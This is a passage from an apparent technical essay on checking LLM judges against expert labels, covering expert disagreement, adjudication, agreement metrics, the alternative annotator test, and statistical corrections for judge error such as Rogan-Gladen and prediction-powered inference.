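The clearest case of a defensible difference comes from Thailand. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained bar examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 essay answers. Every grader had the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's answer. Agreement among the three examiners, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that works for any number of graders), was .75 on the ten answers to two of the questions and below zero on the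 five answers to the third.

That question concerned the authority of company directors. Three candidates reached the right result, but none of them cited the provision that decides the matter, an exception protecting people who deal with a company in good faith. The regulation gives 0 to 1 points for a correct result with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning. It doesn't say which applies when the decisive provision is missing. The examiners and three of the LLM judges graded these answers as follows:

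| | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Examiners' average | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second answer | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third answer | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Nobody had overlooked the missing provision, which all three LLM judges mentioned. The examiners agreed that the result was correct but disagreed about how much a lawyer's conclusion is worth without its legal basis, and both views are defensible. In the exam, one examiner graded all the answers to each question, and B happened to grade this one. If A had graded it, the three candidates would have scored 4 to 6 points lower out of 10.

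Akarajaradwong and colleagues count an average of at least 5 points on these answers as the majority reading, and 22 of the 26 LLM judges reached it. Three fell between that threshold and A's average. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A's average, but it gave one of the three answers 5.5. A developer who compared these judges with one another would not be able to tell that a qualified examiner would fail the answers.

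Saying that the judges "sided with the majority" slightly overstates their agreement, because several gave 5.5 or 6, which is below what B and C mostly gave. On the first answer, the three judges in the table gave grades close to the examiners' average, a grade that none of the examiners would have given. An evaluation that used this average as its expert label would rate the judges as nearly perfect on that answer.

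The study is also very small. The split involves only three answers and one examiner, and nobody knows how many Thai examiners would agree with A. Without those three answers, the human examiners' alpha was .73, close to the .79 of the three LLM judges in the table.

### Choosing a remedy

When experts disagree, a developer can often identify the cause by changing one thing and having them grade again. If the same expert reverses a grade a few weeks later, the first grade may have been a lapse. If two experts agree once they are told the patient's age, the question was incomplete. If neither expert changes their grade after reading the other's reasons, they probably hold different views.

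Lapses and misread criteria call for training and calibration. In calibration, experts grade the same few answers separately, compare their grades, and agree on how each criterion applies to the borderline cases before they grade alone. Nagl reports that high-stakes exams also mix in scripts with known scores to show when a grader has become stricter or more lenient. ClinConsensus used similar checks for most of its case writing. The physicians first had training and a pilot round, colleagues from the same specialty reviewed their cases, and senior physicians checked a sample of 10% to 30%, with more checks for writers whose work was weaker.

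The HealthBench figures suggest that calibration has a better chance of working if physicians go through particular answers and ask what counts as "recommends follow-up", because that is where their verdicts diverge. Telling them to be stricter or more lenient in general would address only the 2.4%.

When the disagreement comes from an incomplete question, training the graders won't help, and someone has to fix the test case. For the ibuprofen question, this means adding the patient's age and medical history. But real patients leave such details out, and an application tested only on complete questions may do badly on incomplete ones. The developer can instead keep the question as it is and have a physician write a criterion for the missing information, so that graders no longer have to imagine the patient's details. For instance, the criterion might require the answer to ask about kidney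 disease before it recommends a dose.

A gap in the criteria works the same way. One sentence in the Thai regulation about missing provisions could have led the examiners to agree. But writing it would have meant choosing between their two views, and whoever is responsible for the exam should make that choice.

If experts have complete information and still disagree for good reasons, the evaluation can accept more than one answer. For numbers, this can be a range, as in GAUGE. For the first Thai answer, it could be the set "1, 7 or 8", which accepts either reading but not the compromise of 5. Nagl cites evidence that judges performed up to 31% worse when developers selected them on labels that forced experts to choose a single answer.

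Legal arguments are harder to grade because nobody can list every acceptable one. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, instructs its judges to credit a departure from the model solution only if it is legally sound. The rule is right, but each judge has to rely on its own legal knowledge to apply it.

Some products need a single answer. A triage chatbot, for example, must either send a patient with a given set of symptoms to hospital or not. The developer must then choose one of the defensible positions, preferably with medical advice. The label records that policy, so a judge or physician who disagrees with it hasn't made a medical error.

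### Adjudication

Adjudication is the usual way to turn conflicting verdicts into one label. Experts who disagree discuss the case, or a senior expert decides it. In a careful version, each expert first grades alone and writes down their reasons. The experts then read each other's reasons and may change their verdicts, and only the cases they still disagree on go to the senior expert.

Discussing a disagreement works well when one expert has seen something the other missed. If an LLM's answer recommends a drug that interacts with one the patient already takes, the expert who noticed can point to the line in the patient's history, and that should settle the matter. The final label is then better, on average, than either expert's first label, and both experts actually agree with it.

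On a question of judgment, the same procedure can produce a label that looks just as reliable but isn't. If the three Thai examiners had voted, the first answer would have received about a 7, and A's reading would have disappeared from the data. A developer choosing the LLM judge that best matches those labels would then choose one with the majority reading, and a judge that graded like A would look defective. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that selecting judges this way guarantees this result. They deliberately didn't calibrate their examiners beforehand, because calibration would have removed the difference they wanted to measure.

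A majority among so few people is also weak evidence of what the profession thinks. Three people answering a yes-or-no question always produce a majority, even if their colleagues are evenly divided. Most of the splits in HealthBench are one physician against one. A third physician would break every tie, but where the profession is evenly divided, the label would depend on which physician was chosen.

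Discussion can also distort grades. Nagl notes that graders are drawn towards a grade they have already seen, and a resident may defer to a chief physician without being persuaded. Having graders share their reasons before they reveal their grades should reduce these effects.

The reasons experts give for their judgments may be incomplete. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model score business proposals the way each of nine experts did. They adapted the model with information about the expert's background, then tried adding the expert's own description of how they scored. For seven of the nine experts, adding the description made the imitation worse, by up to 13 percentage points. The method may be partly to blame, since the model was small and the experts wrote their descriptions after scoring. But the experts may also have been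 unable to fully explain how they scored. If so, two experts could agree on the wording of a criterion and still apply it differently.

Having the experts separately grade a fresh set of answers after the discussion can test whether they now share a standard. If they agree no more often than before, the discussion resolved only the old cases. It also helps to keep the original verdicts with the final label and to record whether the experts were unanimous, came to agree or were overruled. An automated judge's verdict is probably wrong if it contradicts a unanimous panel, but if it contradicts a 2–1 vote, it may simply match the third expert's verdict.

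## Checking an LLM judge against expert labels

Many developers of LLM judges check the verdicts against labels from only a few experts, or from none. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 healthcare studies that used LLM judges. Thirteen involved no human experts in checking the judge, and the other 36 involved a median of three.

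### Finding enough bad answers

Suppose a developer draws 200 answers at random from a medical application, and experts find 180 acceptable and 20 unacceptable. If the judge accepts 162 of the 180, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 94%. If it rejects 12 of the 20, its specificity is 60%, but the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. Even with 200 expert labels, the developer can't tell whether the judge misses one in five unacceptable answers or three in five.

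More labels narrow the interval slowly:

| Random answers labelled | Unacceptable answers among them | Judge rejects | 95% interval for specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 500 | 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 4,000 | 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

Few developers can pay experts to label thousands of answers, so they need a sample with a higher share of bad ones. They can get one by labeling a larger share of the answers that the judge rejected, but the raw counts then overstate the judge's specificity, which is the share of bad answers it rejects. Suppose the judge rejects 1,500 of 10,000 answers. Experts label 100 rejected and 100 accepted answers, and find 40 bad ones in the first group and five in the second. In the sample, the judge caught 40 of 45 bad answers, or 89%. But each rejected answer in the sample represents 15 answers, and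 each accepted one represents 85. The full set therefore contains about 600 bad answers among the rejected and 425 among the accepted, so the specificity is about 59%.

That estimate is no more precise than the one from the random sample. It depends on the five bad answers that the judge accepted, and with so few, the true number of missed answers could be anywhere from about 180 to 950.

It is better to look for bad answers without using the judge's verdicts. The developer can pick questions on which failures are likely, as Jha's medical partners did with their emergency profiles, or answers that users complained about. The developer can also use answers from an older version of the application or plant errors in good answers, but such errors may be easier to spot than those of the current version. The developer should therefore keep the results for these answers separate from those for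 a random sample, which is still needed to estimate how common bad answers are.

### Independent labels

Nagl recommends testing a judge on answers whose outcome is known before experts label anything. An empty answer or a copy of the question should score near zero, and the reference answer should score high. Padding an answer or adding an instruction to give full marks shouldn't raise its score, but deleting the decisive reason should lower it. Catching some faults this way saves the experts' time, though passing the tests shows only that the judge resists known tricks.

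The experts then grade the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or one another's grades and, where possible, without knowing who or what wrote each answer. Seeing the judge's verdicts could sway them and make the judge look better than it is. With three experts per answer, the developer can also measure how often they disagree.

The answers used to improve the judge can't also serve to test it. If a developer rewrites the judge's instructions until the judge reproduces 200 expert labels, high agreement on those 200 doesn't show that it will agree with experts on other answers. Nagl advises splitting the data by task rather than by answer when the claim is about the judge's performance on new tasks. Otherwise an instruction about fever in young babies, added because of one answer, could improve the test result on ten other answers to the same question.

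### What a good agreement figure looks like

With the labels in hand, the developer can calculate Cohen's kappa or another measure that corrects for chance. Published figures offer only a loose idea of what to expect. Li and colleagues, whose larger review covers 134 healthcare studies, compared judges with experts on three measures:

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
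| Raw agreement | 13 | .66 | .83 | .96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | .59 | .78 | .88 |
| Correlation | 13 | .40 | .69 | .94 |

Much of the variation in agreement comes from the tasks. Raw agreement was .89 for checking 13,290 separate statements in summaries of hospital stays, but .73 for counselling replies. The lowest figure, .66, is better than it looks because the judge chose among four labels when matching medical terms to concepts. If the labels were equally common, .66 would correspond to a kappa of .55 with four labels, compared with .32 with two.

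These figures come from a small share of the 134 studies, and researchers whose judge did badly may have been less likely to publish. Two of the cases also show that a figure can depend heavily on how the comparison is set up.

In a study of medical summaries, an LLM judge's agreement with experts was .83 if it had to match at least one expert, and .51 if it had to match the majority. Matching at least one expert is a very weak requirement. If three experts give yes-or-no verdicts and disagree, either verdict matches at least one of them, so the judge can fail only when all three agree. Even a judge that accepts every answer would fail only on those that all three experts reject.

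The other case is a study of chatbots that help choose an antidepressant. Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts and reached a kappa of .78 with human annotators, but only .24 when the concepts had been altered. We can't tell from the drop how many altered concepts the judge got wrong, since kappa can also be low because nearly all the verdicts fall under one label. The drop is still a good reason to include planted errors in a validation, because a developer who had tested the judge only on unaltered material would have expected the higher figure everywhere.

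### "As good as the experts"

Since experts disagree, many researchers check whether the judge agrees with them as well as they agree with one another. Nagl points out that these two levels of agreement are rarely comparable, because researchers usually compare the judge with the experts' majority or average but compare the experts with one another. A majority is easier to match than a single expert because it cancels out individual lapses.

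*Legal Research Bench* had three candidate LLM judges grade the same 341 criteria as its three attorneys. GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority on 87.4% of them. The paper compares this with a human figure of 83.4% and concludes that the judge did at least as well as the attorneys. However, it describes the human figure as the attorneys' agreement with the majority in the text and as agreement between pairs of attorneys in the results table.

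If the table is right, the conclusion no longer follows. Three people giving yes-or-no verdicts either all agree or split two to one, and in a split only one of the three pairs agrees. A pairwise agreement of 83.4% therefore means that the attorneys split on about 25% of the criteria. Each attorney was in the minority on a third of those on average, or about 8% of all criteria, and so agreed with the majority on about 92%:

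| Share of criteria on which they agree | An attorney | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| With the majority | about 92% | 87.4% |
| With another single attorney | 83.4% | between 79% and 88% |

The top row favours the attorneys, because each attorney's own vote helps to form the majority. The bottom row is a fair comparison, but the published totals give only a range for the judge. The judge's figure would be at the upper end if all its errors were on criteria where the attorneys disagreed, and at the lower end if they were all on criteria where the attorneys agreed. GPT-5.4 may therefore have been slightly better or slightly worse than an attorney.

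The advantage also disappears for whole answers. *Legal Research Bench* counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion. By that standard, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority on 86.7% of answers and the attorneys on 87.9%, a negligible difference with only 45 answers. Agreement on single criteria can be a poor predictor of agreement on whole answers. If a judge randomly failed one in ten of the criteria that answers met, it would reject 61% of flawless answers with nine criteria. A developer should therefore measure agreement on whatever the evaluation will report.

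Even in a fair comparison, the agreement among experts can be too low a standard for an LLM judge. In MedHELM, a medical benchmark in the review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, a panel of LLM judges reached an ICC of .47 with clinicians, compared with .43 among the clinicians themselves. Neither figure is high enough to rely on a single score.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that compares the judge and each human annotator with the same people on the same items. It needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items. With physicians A, B and C and 100 answers, it works as follows:

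1. Leave out A. For each answer, calculate the share of the remaining physicians who gave the same verdict as A, and the share who gave the same verdict as the judge.
2. Give the judge a point for every answer on which its share is at least as high as A's, and give A a point for every answer on which A's share is at least as high as the judge's. In a tie, both get a point.
3. Divide each total by the number of answers. The results, ρ(judge) and ρ(A), estimate how often each is at least as close to B and C as the other.
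4. Test whether ρ(judge) is significantly higher than ρ(A) − ε. The allowance ε reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. Do the same for B and C, and correct for having run three tests. The winning rate is the share of annotators against whom the judge wins, and the judge passes if that is at least half.

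Suppose the judge is closer than A to the other two physicians on six answers, A is closer on ten, and they tie on 84. Then ρ(judge) is .90 and ρ(A) is .94. A did slightly better, but the judge still wins because .90 is well above .94 − .2 = .74. Passing therefore means the judge is good enough given its price, though it may be no better than a physician.

The allowance makes the test unsafe when bad answers are rare. Suppose all three physicians accept the same 90 answers and reject the same ten, and the judge accepts all 100. The judge's ρ is .90 and each physician's is 1.00. Since .90 is significantly above 1.00 − .2, the judge wins against all three and passes with a perfect winning rate, even though it missed every bad answer. If half the answers were bad, its ρ would be .50 and it would fail. A developer with mostly good answers should use the variant for unbalanced labels that Calderon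 and colleagues describe.

One study applied the standard test to six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed, but the results depended on what the models were judging. On a dataset of expert ratings of emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity and failed on four of the other nine qualities. A model that passes on overall quality may therefore still fail on safety, so each important criterion needs its own test.

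The test's results also depend on the panel's views. Calderon and colleagues prove that for labels such as "accept" and "reject", a judge that always gives the panel's majority verdict gets the best possible result. Such a judge would do perfectly on the Thai bar-exam answers from the previous section without reflecting the dissenting examiner's defensible reading.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) checks an LLM judge without requiring the same experts to grade every answer, which is often impractical. It repeatedly draws a random set of answers with several human labels each, replaces one human label per answer with the judge's, and checks whether agreement among the labels gets worse. About 100 answers are often enough. On real data, LLMs passed in about half of the set-ups, and whether they passed depended most on the task.

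### Two tests on law exams

An LLM judge can match expert grades on one kind of answer and fail to match them on another. In *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal cases, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had blinded reviewers grade 45 solutions to 15 cases. Each case had one solution from a person working alone, one from a person with AI help and one from a model. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a reference solution and ten general criteria.

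| | 30 solutions by people, half with AI help | 15 solutions by models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the reviewers' average | .76 | .64 |
| Cohen's kappa on pass or fail | .60 | .40 |
| Winning rate | .60 (3 of 5 reviewers) | 0 |
| Average of ρ(judge) | .62 | .41 |

The passing result on human-written solutions is weak evidence. No reviewer had graded more than 21 solutions, far fewer than the recommended 50 to 100, and the 95% interval for the winning rate of .60 runs from .15 to .95. Four of the six judges in the study failed even on these solutions. Nagl and colleagues call the result a promising direction rather than an established finding.

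The failure on model-written solutions has a similar weakness, since a judge is less likely to win when there are half as many solutions. But the average of ρ(judge) also fell, and a smaller sample doesn't lower it in this way. The reviewers agreed about as well on model-written solutions (ICC .69) as on those by people working alone (.71), so the model-written ones don't seem to have been harder to grade. Winning rates dropped for all six judges. The size of the effect is uncertain, but a developer whose application writes all the answers shouldn't rely on a validation with human-written ones.

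BenGER also claims that the judge stays within the range of human disagreement. The judge's grades were 10.8 points out of 100 from the reviewers' average on human-written solutions and 13.1 on model-written ones. The study compares these differences with the 23.9-point gap between the highest and lowest of the three reviewers, which is bound to be larger than one grader's distance from the average. If grades roughly follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means that a fourth reviewer would typically be about 13 points from the average of the three, so the claim holds up on this measure.

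LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams, had a better result than BenGER on model-written answers. Nagl reports that its judge, which compared each answer with a professor's reference answer, passed the alternative annotator test against three experts, so the failure in BenGER doesn't apply to every LLM judge. But the three experts in LEXam had a weighted kappa of only .49 with one another. Passing the test therefore shows that the judge can stand in for one of them, but doesn't establish that its grade for a particular answer is reliable.

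### Errors by direction and severity

Two judges with nearly the same kappa can make very different errors. *Legal Research Bench* reports each judge's false positives and false negatives as shares of all 341 criteria. Dividing them by the number of criteria that the attorneys' majority considered unmet or met gives specificity and sensitivity:

| Judge | Cohen's kappa | Specificity | Sensitivity |
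|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | .72 | 83% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .73 | 91% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .71 | 90% | 85% |

The benchmark uses GPT-5.4 as its judge, whose wrong passes and wrong fails nearly cancel out, so its overall pass rate is closest to the attorneys'. That makes sense for ranking models, but Gemini might be better for a law firm that wants to catch faulty research, because it wrongly passed about 10 of the 110 unmet criteria, compared with about 19 for GPT-5.4. The difference is uncertain because the criteria come from only 45 answers to 15 questions.

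Specificity also gives all bad answers equal weight. Suppose five of the 20 bad answers in the medical sample are dangerous and the other 15 have lesser faults. A judge that catches all five dangerous answers and seven of the others has a specificity of 60%, and so does a judge that catches one dangerous answer and 11 of the others. Experts should therefore record how serious each fault is when they label it. Five dangerous answers are also too few to test a judge on. Even a judge that caught 30 out of 30 could still miss about 10% of such answers, and lowering that figure to 1% would require it to catch about 300 out of 300.

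Reading each answer the judge misgraded helps identify the remedy. If the judge lacked the information that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, it needs a guideline or a better reference answer. If it flagged the problem but deducted only one point, the rubric needs a rule that fails any answer with such an error.

Some disagreements are the experts' mistakes, as Cecil and Freedman found when first readers had overlooked errors. But if experts re-examine only the answers on which they and the judge differ, every label they change increases their agreement with the judge, and errors that both made stay hidden. The review should therefore include some answers on which they agreed, and the experts should not be told which ones.

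### After a change

A validation applies only to one combination of judge, rubric and application. Nagl cites a study in which updates to the judge model shifted its severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000, so an unchanged application could seem to improve or decline by that much. None of the 49 healthcare studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed tested whether the judge's verdicts stayed stable over time.

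The amount of expert work needed for a new check depends on what changed. After an update to the judge or its prompt, the developer can run the new judge on answers that experts have already labelled, which takes almost no extra work. But if the developer keeps adjusting the prompt to fit those answers, they are no longer a fair test of the judge. After a change to the rubric, experts have to regrade the answers on the affected criteria. Labels, like official answers, can also go out of date even if the developer changes nothing.

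A new version of the application needs new expert labels, because the old answers don't contain its new errors. New labels are also needed when the application starts serving a different group of users. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, the judge did worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. They suggest that a judge go through a "silent" trial, in which it grades real cases but clinicians don't see the results, before it plays any part in patient care.

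According to Nagl, the EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, their providers must test them before use, declare how accurate they are and keep logs. These duties apply to an LLM judge that marks law exams, but this part of the Act doesn't cover one that a developer uses to test a legal chatbot.

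## How grading errors distort results and how expert labels correct them

A judge's errors change an application's score in a predictable way. Let p be the application's true pass rate, the share of its answers that experts would accept. The judge accepts a share of these good answers equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the bad ones equal to 1 minus its specificity. The observed pass rate is therefore

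p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose two medical applications have true pass rates of 90% and 85%, and the judge has a sensitivity of .95 and a specificity of .60. Out of 1,000 answers from the first application, the judge accepts 855 of the 900 good ones and 40 of the 100 bad ones, so the observed pass rate is 89.5%. The second application gets 86.75%. The judge's errors shrink the gap between the two applications from 5 points to 2.75.

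This judge accepts 95% of good answers but also 40% of bad ones, so replacing a good answer with a bad one lowers the chance of acceptance by only 55 percentage points, compared with 100 for a perfect judge. Every true difference therefore shrinks to 55% of its size. This factor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often.

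*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that such errors raise low scores and lower high ones. For the judge in the example, the errors cancel out at a true pass rate of 88.9%, but an application with a true pass rate of 50% would score 67.5%.

The ranking is still correct here because the judge makes errors at the same rate on both applications. But suppose the second application's errors are more persuasive, for instance because it gives a plausible explanation with each wrong dose. If the judge's specificity on its answers falls to .30, the ranking reverses:

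| | First application | Second application | Second application, more persuasive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Judge's specificity | .60 | .60 | .30 |
| Observed pass rate | 89.5% | 86.75% | 91.25% |

A developer who requires a pass rate of at least 90% would now reject the application that meets the standard and release the one that doesn't.

### Why more test questions don't help

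Adding test questions narrows the confidence interval around the observed score but does not remove the bias. With 1,000 questions per application, the 95% interval for the difference in scores would typically run from 4.3 points in favour of the second application to 0.8 points in favour of the first, so a careful developer would draw no conclusion. With 10,000 questions, the interval would run from 0.9 to 2.6 points in favour of the second, and the developer would be confident that the second application was better when it was actually worse.

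Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, produced a false finding of this kind from 860 real essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters' scores showed no significant difference between the topics (p = .47). Six LLM judges, most of them small models, also scored the essays. Their average score had a weighted kappa of .66 with the raters on a random sample, which many researchers would consider good enough. Yet a standard test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = .0002), mainly because the judges overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06.

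High agreement with experts doesn't rule out such bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with the correct labels on a share r of answers, its score can still be wrong by up to 1 − r in either direction. The judge in the example agrees with experts on 91.5% of the first application's answers, so that agreement rate allows an error of up to 8.5 points. Two applications would have to differ by more than 17 points for that rate to guarantee the right ranking. For applications one or two points apart, the judge would need to agree with experts on more than 99% of answers.

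In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, the risk of a false finding was highest when the weighted kappa or ICC was between .8 and .9. A likely reason is that a consistent judge adds too little random noise to hide a small bias, so the bias is more likely to look like a real difference than it would with a less consistent judge.

A judge that is weaker than the applications it grades can even reverse their ranking. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the judge would answer 70 of them correctly. Application A gets those 70 and 10 others right, while application B gets those 70 and 20 others right. On the 30 questions the judge would get wrong, it marks right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right. A therefore scores 90% and B scores 80%, although B is better, and any further improvement would lower either application's score.

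Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge's grades reverse the ranking of applications whenever the questions have two possible answers and the better applications get everything right that the judge gets right. Real cases are less extreme. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test. When they used its answers to grade the ten leading models, the ranking changed a great deal but did not fully reverse.

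### Solving for the true pass rate

A developer who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for p:

p = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the first application, it gives (.895 + .60 − 1) / .55 = 90%, which is the true rate.

The method works only if the judge is more likely to accept a good answer than a bad one, so that the denominator is positive. If the denominator is close to zero, the division magnifies small errors. The sensitivity and specificity must also be correct for the answers in the test, so the developer has to estimate them from expert labels on similar answers.

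Lee and colleagues favour this estimator because the labelled answers don't need the same mix of good and bad as the test set. A developer can therefore include extra bad answers to measure specificity. In principle, the same labels can be reused for every new version of an application, which would save a lot of expert time.

But reusing labels is risky because the judge's error rates can differ between applications. If the developer applies the specificity of .60 to the second application when the true figure is .30, the formula turns 91.25% into 93.2%. The correction then makes the comparison worse, because it widens the second application's false lead from 1.75 points to 3.2.

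Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, observed the same failure with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but appeared 12.7 points less accurate when Mistral Large judged the answers. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models widened this false gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (J = .09) than for Qwen (J = .38).

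When Fiedler estimated separate error rates for each model, the corrected difference was close to zero, but its interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to show which model performed better.

Even with a much better judge, the estimator can waste expert labels. Suppose experts label 200 random answers from the first application, and the developer uses those labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. With unlimited judge verdicts, the corrected pass rate has a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. The share of the 200 answers that the experts accepted also estimates the pass rate, with a margin of only 4.2 points, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by using the expert labels alone.

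### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids this waste by using the expert labels to measure the judge's bias directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientific data in general, and it works for LLM judges without modification. Experts label n randomly chosen answers, and the judge grades those and N others. The estimate is

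judge's pass rate on the N other answers − (judge's pass rate on the n labelled answers − experts' pass rate on the same answers)

The part in brackets estimates how much the judge overstates the acceptance rate. Suppose the judge accepts 89.5% of nearly 10,000 answers. On the 200 that experts labelled, the judge accepts 91.5% and the experts accept 91%. The judge overstates the rate by half a percentage point on the labelled answers, so the corrected estimate is 89.5% − 0.5%, or 89%. The developer can make this correction without knowing which answers the judge gets wrong or why.

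The estimate has the variance

(variance of judge's verdict minus expert's verdict) / n + (variance of judge's verdict) / N

where each verdict counts as 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". More judge verdicts shrink the second term almost to zero, but only more expert labels shrink the first. The judge's verdicts can establish very precisely how often the judge accepts an answer, but only the experts' labels can establish how often it is right to do so.

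If the judge is poor, its verdicts can make this estimate less precise than the expert labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the judge's verdicts a weight, λ:

experts' pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

Setting λ to 0 removes the judge's influence, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. The method calculates the best λ from the data, so for large samples the estimate is essentially never less precise than one based on the expert labels alone. In the example, the best λ is about .53. The judge accepted 91.5% of the labelled answers but 89.5% of the others, which suggests that the labelled answers were better than average. The estimate is therefore 91% − .53 × 2%, or about 89.9%.

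The methods differ considerably in precision when the true pass rate is 90%:

| Estimate from 200 random expert labels | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±6.5 points |
| Expert labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±3.5 points |

These figures assume unlimited judge verdicts, and even then the gain is modest. The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. With the best weight and unlimited verdicts, n expert labels are worth n / (1 − ρ²). In the example, ρ is about .54, so 200 labels are worth about 280. Under Arawjo's version of the formula for a limited number of verdicts, the 200 labels are worth about 260 when the judge has graded 1,000 answers in total and about 279 when it has graded 10,000. Grading a million more answers would add the equivalent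 of two or three expert labels.

The judge helps even less with the second application, because its errors are persuasive. The correlation between the judge's grades and the experts' falls to about .32, so 200 expert labels combined with the judge's grades are only as precise as about 222 expert labels alone. If experts label 200 answers from each application, the corrected difference of five points has a margin of error of about 5.9 points, so the developer can't yet tell which application is better. With 400 labels from each, the margin falls to about 4.1 points, which is small enough to tell. Labeling that many answers is expensive, but relying on the raw scores would have led the developer to choose the wrong application.

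The correction worked on Arawjo's essay data. With 30 human labels per topic, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = .31). Arawjo then repeated the analysis 300 times, each time choosing at random which essays to label. The corrected test found a significant difference in 5% of the repetitions, which is the false positive rate the test allows.

Fiedler's results were less reassuring. In mathematics, Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, the weighted method estimated Gemma's lead at −0.9 points, with an interval that included the true value, while the raw scores and the shared Rogan-Gladen correction both put Qwen ahead with high confidence. In biology, the weighted method put the right model ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points. The true lead was 4.8 points, just below the interval of 5.9 to 23.7. An unlucky sample of labelled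 answers could explain this error, since a judge this inaccurate does little to correct for one.

The method requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers under test, so the developer can't use labels from an older version of the application. The developer also can't use the sample's labels to improve the judge, because the correction would then be too small.

### Why a judge saves at most half the labels

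Dorner and colleagues proved that, for accept-or-reject verdicts, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box and chooses at random which answers experts label can be more precise than weighted prediction-powered inference. They also proved that if the judge is no better at grading than the application is at answering, ρ² is at most one half, so using the judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed for a given precision by at most half.

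Here, a judge is "no better" than the application if it agrees with the correct labels on at least half the answers, but on no larger a share than the application gets right. If the application gives ten bad answers in every 100, such a judge makes at least ten grading errors in every 100.

The most informative judge of this kind would catch all ten bad answers and wrongly reject ten good ones. Half its rejections would be mistakes, and only experts could identify them. Its ρ² would be .44, making 200 expert labels as informative as 360 would be without the judge. If its ten errors were instead to accept the ten bad answers, the judge would accept everything and its verdicts would provide no information. As bad answers become rarer, the best-case gain in the effective number of expert labels approaches a factor of two but never exceeds it.

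The judge in the main example is slightly better than the assumption allows, making 8.5 grading errors per 100 answers while the application makes ten. For such cases, Dorner and colleagues give a higher limit of 2/ε, where ε is the judge's error rate divided by the application's. Here that limit is about 2.4. The actual factor is only 1.4, mainly because the judge misses four of every ten bad answers.

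The experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench support the theory. The factor was almost always below two, and often well below two on MMLU, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model under test. With accept-or-reject verdicts, it exceeded two only when the best models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are now old, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the application, so it remains if applications improve as fast as judges.

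The limit does not apply when grading is much easier than answering, and expert reference answers and rubrics can make it so. For the lease question, the judge only had to compare two figures. Suppose a good reference answer raised the judge's sensitivity to .98 and its specificity to .90. For an application with a true pass rate of 90%, 200 expert labels would then be worth about 720. An hour an expert spends on reference answers may therefore save more labelling than any statistical method, particularly if the developer reuses the questions for many versions of the application.

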